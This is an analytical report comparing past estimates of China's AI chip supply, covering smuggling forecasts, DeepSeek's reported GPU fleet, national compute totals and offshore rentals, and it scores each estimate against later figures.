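The 2023 forecasts of chip smuggling were almost certainly too low. Grunewald and Fist recall that in October 2023 they saw a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. That figure is 7% of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024. Grunewald and Aird's forecast of 5,500 chips for 2025 is 2% of Epoch AI's median for that year and 3% of ChinaTalk's. Both medians are also above 200,000, the top of Grunewald and Aird's 95% interval. A policy change partly explains the gap. Grunewald and Aird published on 4 October 2023, when Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800 to China. The US government banned those sales later that month, which gave Chinese buyers much more reason to use smugglers.

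Epoch AI's medians fall inside the earlier CNAS and ChinaTalk intervals, whether measured in chips or in H100e. For CNAS this is a very easy test to pass, because the top of its interval is 45 times the bottom. In chips, R against Epoch AI is 0.80 for CNAS in 2024 and 0.77 for ChinaTalk in 2025.

The later studies are also a weak check on the earlier ones. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale method is largely the CNAS model with wider ranges. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback. The main new evidence behind Epoch AI's higher total is a set of allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, which remain disputed or untested. Convictions would confirm that smuggling took place, but researchers would still have to guess how much went undetected.

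More cases are likely. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), a Reuters story from December, reports that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness in continuing investigations. The number of chips in those cases, and when they were smuggled, will provide the first real test of Epoch AI's 25% detection rate. If prosecutors keep finding large schemes from 2024 and 2025, that rate will look reasonable or even too high. If they find only small ones, Epoch AI's list probably already included most of the smuggled chips, and the true total is likely to be near or below the bottom of its interval.

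## DeepSeek's reported 50,000 GPUs

One company's chips should be easier to count than a whole country's, and the best-known attempt concerns DeepSeek, an AI developer that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on only 2,048 Nvidia chips, and a month later it released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1. In congressional testimony, Gregory Allen said many commentators had concluded that US export controls had failed and that strong models did not need huge numbers of advanced chips. He rejected the second conclusion, which would look much weaker if DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 chips.

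### Two claims with the same number

The claim became famous on 23 January 2025 (Newsio, *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S*, 2025), when Alexandr Wang spoke to CNBC at Davos. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to American AI companies. Zafar, in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, quotes Wang's "understanding" that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because they broke US export controls. Wang gave no source. Saleem, in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*, soon dropped the hedge and wrote that Wang had "declared" the number.

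Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, used the same number within days in an essay defending export controls, but he was repeating a different claim from Wang's. He referred to 50,000 "Hopper generation chips", cited SemiAnalysis, and warned that the report might not be true. According to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*, Amodei described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s.

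On 31 January, SemiAnalysis wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that it believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers, and added that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". heise's *DeepSeek*, which gives the full breakdown, suggests that Wang confused the H100 with the Hopper generation it belongs to. That is the most likely explanation, since SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months.

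| Chip | SemiAnalysis's count | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| All Hoppers | 50,000 | | 24,500 |
| A100 (older generation) | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,200 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 |

The 50,000 H100s Wang claimed would do twice as much arithmetic as the mix of 50,000 Hopper GPUs SemiAnalysis estimated. That advantage disappears for generating text, because the H20s in SemiAnalysis's mix would give it about 12% more total memory bandwidth.

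SemiAnalysis may also have counted chips that had not arrived. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more H20's" but did not specify how many of the 30,000 H20s it already held. If DeepSeek held none of them, its number of Hoppers falls from 50,000 to 20,000, but its computing power falls only from 24,500 to 20,000 H100e.

The two claims also imply very different amounts of smuggling. In SemiAnalysis's version, only the 10,000 H100s, which heise attributes to the grey market, need to have been obtained in breach of US rules. Wang's version requires 50,000 smuggled H100s, more than half of the Hoppers in CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. That would have been a remarkable share for a company with, by Patel and colleagues' estimate, about 150 staff.

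SemiAnalysis published little evidence for its count and referred readers to a model it sells to subscribers. It mentioned that DeepSeek had claimed access to tens of thousands of GPUs in its job advertisements. Estimates of Nvidia's sales to China do not rule out the count, since 10,000 H800s would be about 9% of the H800s sold there, and 30,000 H20s about 2% of the H20s.

### What DeepSeek had disclosed

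By January 2025, DeepSeek had disclosed two groups of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said it owned 10,000 A100s, according to Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025). High-Flyer had bought them in 2021, before the export controls. The V3 paper disclosed the other group, 2,048 H800s. Together, the two groups equal about 5,250 H100e, a fifth of SemiAnalysis's total and about a tenth of Wang's.

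People often cited the 2,048 H800s against the larger numbers, but they were only the chips DeepSeek used for one training run. The V3 paper reports 2,788,000 GPU-hours:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,360 hours, or 57 days

Other chips could have been serving users, running experiments or handling High-Flyer's trading during those 57 days. The paper states that its cost figure excludes earlier research. The number of GPUs used in a training run also doesn't show how many a company has. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 49,152 H100s, as Sherwood News notes, but planned to have more than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025.

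V3's training run isn't evidence of a 50,000-GPU fleet either. Cunningham suggests that a final run may use a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. If V3's run used a fifth, the whole project needed about 14 million GPU-hours, which 1,600 H800s could supply in a year. If it used a twentieth, the project needed 6,400 chips. DeepSeek could have developed V3 with far fewer chips than SemiAnalysis thought it had, though it also needed chips to serve users.

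Patel and colleagues found it suspicious that DeepSeek did not say in the original R1 paper how much computing the model took, and thought the answer would have revealed a larger fleet. In the version *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s. The omission is therefore no longer a reason to suspect a hidden fleet, but the new number also covers only a training run, not all of DeepSeek's chips.

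### Could High-Flyer have paid for them?

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. They also wrote that the hedge fund High-Flyer had funded DeepSeek itself. High-Flyer may not have had that much to spend, because a hedge fund's clients own most of the money it manages. The fund can spend only its fees, its share of the profits and its own capital.

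If High-Flyer charged 2% of assets a year plus a fifth of the gains, and its investments returned 10% a year, its annual income would be 4% of assets. To provide DeepSeek with $2.5 billion over four years, it would have to manage about $16 billion and spend all of its income on DeepSeek. Newspapers in early 2025 generally reported that it managed about $8 billion.

This makes the estimate doubtful but doesn't rule it out. DeepSeek would not yet have paid all the operating costs, or for H20s still on order, and High-Flyer may have earned much more than 4%. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Liang had put about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) of personal money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round. That would have covered the whole bill, but Liang may not have had the money before 2025.

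SemiAnalysis was "confident" only about a smaller sum, that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At the middle of the price ranges used earlier for Nvidia's sales to China, $500 million would buy the 10,000 A100s and about 13,000 H800s.

Cost is stronger evidence against Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Servers with that many would cost about $2 billion at ordinary prices, and more on the black market.

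### The leaked investor call

The most useful later evidence is a transcript of Liang answering investors' questions, which spread online in July 2026. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the leak to 23 July. The call itself took place in May, although Cunningham links it to a funding round in July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, dates the call to May, and Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published the text, reports that the document is dated 20 May. Weeks before the leak, the South China Morning Post described an online investor meeting in May. The transcript also fits that month, since Liang mentions a model released at the end of April and expects the next at the end of June.

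The text is probably genuine. An institution that invested in DeepSeek told National Business Daily that it was. Fortune (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reports that Liang paused a second funding round partly out of frustration at the leak, and he would be unlikely to react that way to a fake. But Bloomberg had not verified the text, and DeepSeek had not confirmed it as of October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

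The transcript's individual numbers are less certain than the text as a whole, because speech-recognition software produced it and an AI system tidied it. Huxiu warns that names and figures may be wrong, and some clearly are. For example, Liang appears to discuss an AI model called "Office", which is almost certainly Anthropic's Opus.

In the full transcript, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H-equivalents" in total, that most of them arrived in the previous month or two, and that its computing power in 2025 was fairly small. The number appears twice in the passage, so a mishearing is unlikely. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* also reports it, as 20,000 equivalents of Nvidia's H series.

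Liang did not define the unit. It probably means the H100 or H800, which do arithmetic at the same speed. It is very unlikely to mean the H20, because 20,000 H20s have only as much computing power as 3,000 H100s, less than DeepSeek had disclosed years earlier.

If the unit is the H100, and "most" means more than half, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 H100s before about March 2026. More than a year earlier, SemiAnalysis had credited it with 27,700 and Wang had credited it with 50,000. R would then be at least 2.8 for SemiAnalysis and at least 5 for Wang.

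SemiAnalysis's estimate exceeds that ceiling mainly because it includes 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which alone come to twice the ceiling. DeepSeek could have owned all 30,000 H20s, 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s, about 42,000 chips, and still have had the computing power of only about 9,700 H100s. SemiAnalysis could therefore have been fairly close on the number of chips but overestimated their computing power by a factor of nearly three.

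SemiAnalysis and Liang may also have counted different sets of chips. SemiAnalysis included chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, while Liang may have meant only DeepSeek's own. Rented chips are a less likely explanation, because Liang says DeepSeek built all its own clusters.

Liang also had a reason to give a low number, because he was speaking to investors whose money would largely go on chips, and a small fleet made that plan more attractive. Fear of US export controls is a weaker reason to doubt the figure, because Liang spoke openly about them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* translates him as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". This gives some support to Wang's suspicion that DeepSeek had chips it could not discuss, but Liang was describing what it could buy in 2026, and he gave no number.

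Nobody has confirmed that DeepSeek had 50,000 GPUs in January 2025. Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s is very probably wrong. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips remains untested because no one has published an inventory. The transcript is good evidence that SemiAnalysis overestimated the computing power, but it does not refute the estimate while the unit and the treatment of High-Flyer's chips are unclear.

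### Why a new count may not settle it

DeepSeek's fleet is now growing so fast that a current count would reveal little about its earlier size. On the May call, Liang expected large deliveries over the following months, nearly all from Nvidia, and said that spending 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026 would be an excellent result for the purchasing team. Huawei had also offered DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s. Liang considered these equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, or 10,000 H100e at the usual conversion for Blackwells. Using Epoch AI's rating for the 950, they are equivalent to about 8,000 H100e. Cunningham considers Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one Nvidia chip reasonable for running models but thinks it overstates the Ascends' performance in training, where one of Nvidia's GB300s does the work of eight to ten Ascends.

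DeepSeek has since planned to use 160,000 Ascends in Inner Mongolia, ten times Huawei's original offer. They would provide about 82,000 H100e. If they arrive, DeepSeek will have far more than 50,000 H100e, regardless of how many it had when Wang spoke.

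## Estimates of China's total AI compute

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total computing power on consecutive days. Aqib Zakaria counted chips and got about 2.8 million H100e. Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI services and training runs would need, and also got about 2.8 million. They compared results only after both had finished, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that the estimates might be roughly right.

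### The count of chips

Zakaria's total is the sum of four channels:

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

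As with the smuggling interval, Zakaria added the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together, which makes the range for the total too wide. If the errors are unrelated, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. There is little reason to expect an error about Nvidia's past sales to coincide with one about rentals in Malaysia, so the narrower range follows better from Zakaria's inputs. But neither range covers chips that the count misses, such as the cheaper Nvidia cards that IDC seems to include.

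Zakaria compares the 2.8 million H100e with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million for the whole world and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total. The chips inside China come to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of that total. The rest of the 2.8 million belongs to companies outside China, which could rent it to other customers when the contracts end.

### Epoch AI's total

Epoch AI's smuggling study says the alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of the computing power China had bought legally or made itself. This implies that legal and domestic supply was about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 for smuggling gives about 1.9 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, within a few per cent of Zakaria's figure excluding rentals.

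Most of this agreement comes from shared data, because Epoch AI's counts of Nvidia and Huawei chips make up 1.14 million of Zakaria's 1.8 million H100e. The other differences nearly cancel out. Zakaria's smuggling figure is about 210,000 lower than Epoch AI's, but Zakaria also counts 160,000 from Alibaba's T-Head and seven other small makers, which Epoch AI's 1.2 million seems to leave out.

Combining Zakaria's estimate, which covers more chipmakers, with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips gives about 2 million H100e. This is probably the best available figure for chips in China at the end of 2025. The uncertainty about smuggling alone would put the total anywhere between 1.7 and 3 million.

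### The official figure

China's government publishes a total of its own. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, reports that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The number comes from the National Data Administration, and Xinhua's account of the same publication specifies 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second:

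1.59 million petaflops ÷ 0.99 petaflops per H100 ≈ 1.6 million H100s

Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China is 13% above the Chinese officials' figure, and Epoch AI's is about 16% above it. This comparison is stronger evidence than the agreement between Zakaria and Epoch AI, because the officials presumably did not start from Epoch AI's spreadsheet. However, its value depends on what the officials counted.

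Neither account specifies whether the ratings are dense. If they were all doubled ratings, which assume the chip skips zeros, the total would be only 0.8 million H100e. That is well below the supply of legal and domestic chips alone, so either many of those chips were not in use or most of the ratings are dense. Neither account states whether the figure covers private company clusters, smuggled chips or small inference cards. Local governments may gain from reporting a large number, while a company with smuggled chips may prefer to report fewer.

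Xinhua adds that China had built 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards each. Together they have at least 420,000 cards, or about 160,000 H100e if the cards match the average chip in Zakaria's count. That minimum is a tenth of the official total, so either many of the clusters are far larger than 10,000 cards or most of the computing power is in smaller installations.

Officials also cannot monitor all of this computing power. At the end of December 2025, the head of the National Data Administration announced that a national trial platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops (54% of the published total) and dispatch work to 96,000 petaflops (6%), according to 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. Data on the rest must come from another source, perhaps surveys of operators.

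Estimates of China's total AI compute have changed quickly. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that a vice minister of industry gave a figure of 788 exaflops (788,000 petaflops) for June 2025. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) give later figures. The table converts all of these figures as if they were dense 16-bit ratings.

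| End of | Exaflops | H100e | Average added per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 135,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 98,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 102,000 |
| July 2026 | over 2,450 | over 2.48 million | over 268,000 |

The growth of about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026 is believable, because half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output would supply 440,000 of it. The official total's rise of 810,000 H100e in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. It roughly equals Huawei's output for those six months plus all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during the whole year. Operators may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, or officials may have started counting more sites. The jump in July probably reflects a change of source,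 because the July figure came from China's planning commission and the June figure from the industry ministry.

The official series suggests a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but that figure could plausibly be off by several hundred thousand in either direction.

### Counting clusters and buildings

An earlier approach was to list known machines. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected about 500 AI supercomputers and found that China had about 15% of their combined performance, against 75% for the United States. They estimated that their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total as of March 2025.

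With coverage that low, the method can estimate China's share but not its total. The 15% applies to all of China's chips only if Chinese machines were as likely to be listed as American ones. Chinese companies have had reasons to publicise less since the export controls began, which would make 15% too low, but American companies also keep many clusters secret. Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million inside China is a smaller share, 9%, but it is for a date nine months later, after a year of very fast American building. The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't strongly support each other.

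Satellite images now allow researchers to find unannounced clusters. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI hardware. It puts the campus's computing power at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Images can show that a building exists and roughly how much power and cooling it has, but not which chips are inside or whether the racks are full.

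Nobody has yet turned this into a national count of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, and noted that published estimates had differed 15-fold. Even at 4 kilowatts per H100e, which is a high allowance, 2 million H100e would need 8 gigawatts, about a third of that capacity. Data-centre capacity therefore does not rule out any of the totals above.

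### Working back from demand

Corvino began with inference, meaning the running of finished models for users, and put it at 237,000 H100e working continuously. Inference chips are never busy all the time, since traffic drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumed that 55% of them are working at any moment:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

Training needed a different method, because a cluster runs flat out for weeks and then does something else. Corvino took DeepSeek's published 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, raised it by half on the suspicion that Chinese laboratories understate their computing, and imagined how many such runs five large companies, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military-linked bodies would make in a year. With research and video, image and driving models included, the result was about 298 million H100e-hours, or some 70 runs the size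 of the adjusted V3. Corvino assumed that training clusters are active for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which gives 2,336 hours per chip:

298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

The sum is about 558,000 H100e. Corvino treats this as a floor, the fewest chips that could do the work. The last step divides by 20%, the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment:

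558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Corvino is open about how much of this is guesswork. One example is the largest inference item, 50,000 H100e for companies using models through an API. It starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 customers use over a trillion tokens a year and 9,000 use over 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, their minimum use would occupy 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added a guess for other American companies and set China at 40% of the American total. That total must have been about 125,000 H100e, so the guess accounts for two-thirds of it.

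The estimate depends even more on how many tokens a chip is assumed to process. Corvino allows about 1,000 H100e for 300 million casual users who each consume 1,000 tokens a day. At the rate used for companies, those users would need nearly 16,000 H100e, though Corvino may have assumed that casual users get much smaller models.

A ChinaTalk reader raised a larger objection of the same kind. China's State Council Information Office has claimed that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that would require 7.3 million H100e running continuously, 31 times Corvino's figure for all inference. But that rate is only about 220 tokens per second, and an H100 processed 6,288 prompt tokens per second in the Huawei CloudMatrix paper's comparison. If all 140 trillion were prompt tokens processed at that speed, about 258,000 H100s could handle them. Real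 traffic also includes generated text, which is slower to process, and runs on models of many sizes. The official token count is therefore not enough to confirm or refute Corvino's figure of 237,000.

### What the agreement proves

Corvino's last step has a more basic problem. If 20% is the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, it should divide the number of chips that are working. Corvino instead divided the 558,000, which already includes idle inference chips and training clusters between runs. Spread over the year, 298 million hours of training keep about 34,000 H100e busy, so the calculation should be:

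(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

This is half the published result and lower than every supply-side count of the chips inside China. The 20% could instead mean the share of purchased chips that operators have installed and made available. The 2.8 million figure would then still be correct, but 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, in reserve or waiting to be switched on. Some of China's hardware surely is, but four-fifths is hard to believe when companies pay black-market prices for more.

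Even without this correction, the match proves little, because the final divisor was very uncertain. Corvino considered 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. If every value in that range was equally likely and every other input was held fixed, the chance of landing within 10% of Zakaria's total was about one in five. Corvino based the choice of 20% on conversations and on values that others had proposed. If some of those people had formed their views by comparing visible workloads with estimates of China's chips, the demand-side estimate was not fully independent of the supply side.

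The two totals may not cover the same hardware either. Corvino's total covers chips that China has bought and installed, while more than a third of Zakaria's is rented abroad. Compared with only the 1.8 million H100e inside China, Corvino's estimate has an R of about 1.5. If Corvino's estimate was meant to include rented chips, the two totals still match, but then the 20% can't be a share of chips China has purchased.

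ChinaTalk's own totals have also changed slightly. Corvino gives the supply-side figure as 2.7 million, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gives the two totals as "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". These differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty, but they make the close match between the two totals seem less remarkable.

Corvino also modelled scenarios for the end of 2026, which can now be scored provisionally. The fleet would reach about 5 million H100e if inference grew twofold, 11 million if it grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold. Corvino thought tenfold growth unlikely but saw no particular reason for China to fall short of the world's fivefold growth in tokens. In October IFP estimated that China would have 4.6 million H100e at the end of the year, including rented capacity, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *中 AI 연산력 46%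 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). Measured against that estimate, R is 1.1 for the twofold scenario, 2.4 for the fivefold and 4.8 for the tenfold.

IFP's total is itself a forecast, though a reasonable one. About 3.6 million of it would be inside China. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and the H200s delivered by October to the 2 million at the end of 2025 would give roughly 3 million. Smugglers and the smaller chipmakers would have to supply the other 600,000 or so, which is possible if smuggling continued at close to Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025. The official figure of about 2.5 million for July is also consistent with the forecast. A total of 11 million therefore looks far too high. Corvino's scenarios did not account for each chip processing more tokens, which lets the number of tokens grow much faster than the number of chips.

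### Capacity rented abroad

Rentals have the least evidence of the four items in Zakaria's count. Zakaria set a range for each known project, used a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones, and simulated the total. The most important input is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, but none would answer.

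Two of the better-documented deals account for about an eighth of Zakaria's estimate, so the other seven-eighths must come from the rest of the model. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* (Tom's Hardware). At 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals total about 128,000 H100e.

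King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated lower and upper bounds instead. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the sum of reported rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent chips out, and what America's leading laboratories use. The remaining 9 million is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound, in which case Zakaria's estimate is about 50% too high.

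IFP expected about 1 million H100e of remote access by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Zakaria's estimate of 1 million was for the spring, and rentals were growing fast, so IFP would presumably have given a lower number for that date.

King also calculates that ChinaTalk's one million H100e would raise China's computing power by at least 80%. That implies a base of no more than 1.25 million H100e, which seems to leave out smuggled chips. On a base of 2 million, the increase would be about 50%.

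China's total compute is hard to estimate partly because it is unclear what to count. A Chinese company may reserve a whole cluster for years (the Carnegie Endowment describes contracts of five to seven years in Southeast Asia), or it may rent by the hour from a provider with many other customers. Reserving a cluster resembles owning the chips, but hourly rental doesn't correspond to any obvious number of chips. The 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips could count as either smuggled or rented, depending on where they are.

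Chinese companies can probably use rented chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same building. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle than the delay.

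### Will the new US rule produce data?

Nobody collected figures on rentals, partly because nobody was required to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changed this on 19 November 2026. It requires anyone supplying advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

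The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Every large deal in Zakaria's model is well over that. Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

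If they apply for licences, BIS should learn who rents how much from whom, which no outsider has known. The public may not find out, because US export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and BIS gave no figure for Chinese rentals when it announced the rule. A total could still become public through testimony to Congress, as Kessler's figure of 200,000 did, and listed cloud companies may have to tell shareholders about revenue they lose.

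Even the government's data will have gaps. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos and products, which uses a lot of chips at companies like ByteDance. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count those sites together, and some may rearrange their business to stay below the threshold. American-owned companies can avoid a separate licence for chips sent to five high-risk countries, including Malaysia, if the exporter files reports. But the reporting requirement applies to shipments, so the reports may not show who later rents the chips.

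The rule is also changing the rentals that it might have helped to measure. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia now requires its partners to meet a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers for overseas rentals, which suggests that some had been renting mostly to Chinese companies. 정 reports that a developer from the United Arab Emirates that had reportedly supplied Nvidia capacity to Alibaba cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. IFP assumed that earlier trends would continue when it forecast 2.8 million H100e of remote access by the end of 2027, so it may never be possible to test the forecast fairly. A provider that drops its Chinese customers before February does not need to apply, so BIS may never learn how much the provider had been renting to them.

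## Which methods erred, and in which direction

The table lists the main estimates from lowest to highest R. A check is strong if it comes from company accounts or statements, medium if it comes from a tracker, official statistics or a partly modelled sales figure, and weak if it comes from a later estimate or a leak.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Later figure | R | Check | Likely cause of error |
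|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird: 5,500 chips smuggled in 2025 | Oct 2023 | Forecast by smuggling route | 280,000 | 0.02 | Weak | Tighter controls weeks later; more bulk buying |
| Patel and colleagues: 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026 | Sept 2025 | Component limit | 1.5 million | 0.17–0.20 | Weak, provisional | Chip redesigned to avoid HBM; leftover memory |
| JP Morgan: 25,000–30,000 Cambricon chips in 2025 | 2025 | Foundry output | 110,200 | 0.23–0.27 | Strong | Left out chips already in production |
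| Commerce Department: at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | June 2025 | Official assessment | 812,000 | at most 0.25 | Medium | Probably left out TSMC dies |
| Financial Times: 200,000 910Bs in 2024 | Feb 2025 | Unnamed sources | 400,000–450,000 | 0.44–0.50 | Weak | Perhaps the same omission |
| McGuire: 400,000 Ascends in 2025 | Dec 2025 | Reading of other estimates | 812,000 | 0.49 | Medium | Forecast for 2026 applied to 2025 |
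| Bloomberg: 450,000–700,000 Ascends in 2025 | Sept 2025 | Unnamed sources | 812,000 | 0.55–0.86 | Medium | Plan reported in dies |
| ChinaTalk: 216,000 chips smuggled in 2025 | Apr 2026 | Simulation | 280,000 | 0.77 | Weak | Unclear |
| Grunewald and Fist: 136,000 chips smuggled in 2024 | June 2025 | Sellers × volume | 169,000 | 0.80 | Weak | Too little weight on bulk buyers |
| SemiAnalysis: 900,000 H20s in 2024 | Oct 2024 | Unpublished model | 1.09 million | 0.83 | Medium | Unclear |
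| Bernstein: 700,000 Ascends in 2025 | 2025 | Enquiries among suppliers | 812,000 | 0.86 | Medium | Perhaps IDC's wider scope |
| Patel and colleagues: 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | Sept 2025 | Dies and memory | 812,000 | 0.99 | Medium | None visible |
| IDC: 116,000 Cambricon cards in 2025 | Apr 2026 | Tracker | 110,200 | 1.05 | Strong, perhaps not independent | Small edge chips |
| ChinaTalk: 1.8 million H100e inside China | Apr 2026 | Supply-side count | 1.6 million | 1.13 | Medium | Unclear scope of official figure |
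| Goldman Sachs: 145,000 Cambricon chips in 2025 | 2025 | Bank forecast | 110,200 | 1.32 | Strong | Unclear |
| ChinaTalk: 2.8 million H100e | Apr 2026 | Demand-side | 1.8 million | 1.5 | Weak | Guessed share of chips in use |
| SemiAnalysis: DeepSeek had 27,700 H100e | Jan 2025 | Unpublished model | under 10,000 | at least 2.8 | Weak | H100s and H800s it may not have had |
| Grunewald: 480,000 H200s in 2026 | 2025–26 | Policy forecast | 75,000–130,000 by October | about 4–6 | Strong, provisional | Beijing restricted imports |
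| IDC: 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025 | Apr 2026 | Tracker | 490,000 H20s | 4.5 | Strong for H20s only | Counts other products |

Most of the low ratios are for chips that Chinese firms made or smugglers brought in. The forecast that was furthest too high was for chips that the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell. The two errors may be connected, because Chinese buyers who cannot get legal chips turn to Huawei and to smugglers. A forecaster who expects too many legal imports will therefore tend to expect too few domestic and smuggled chips.

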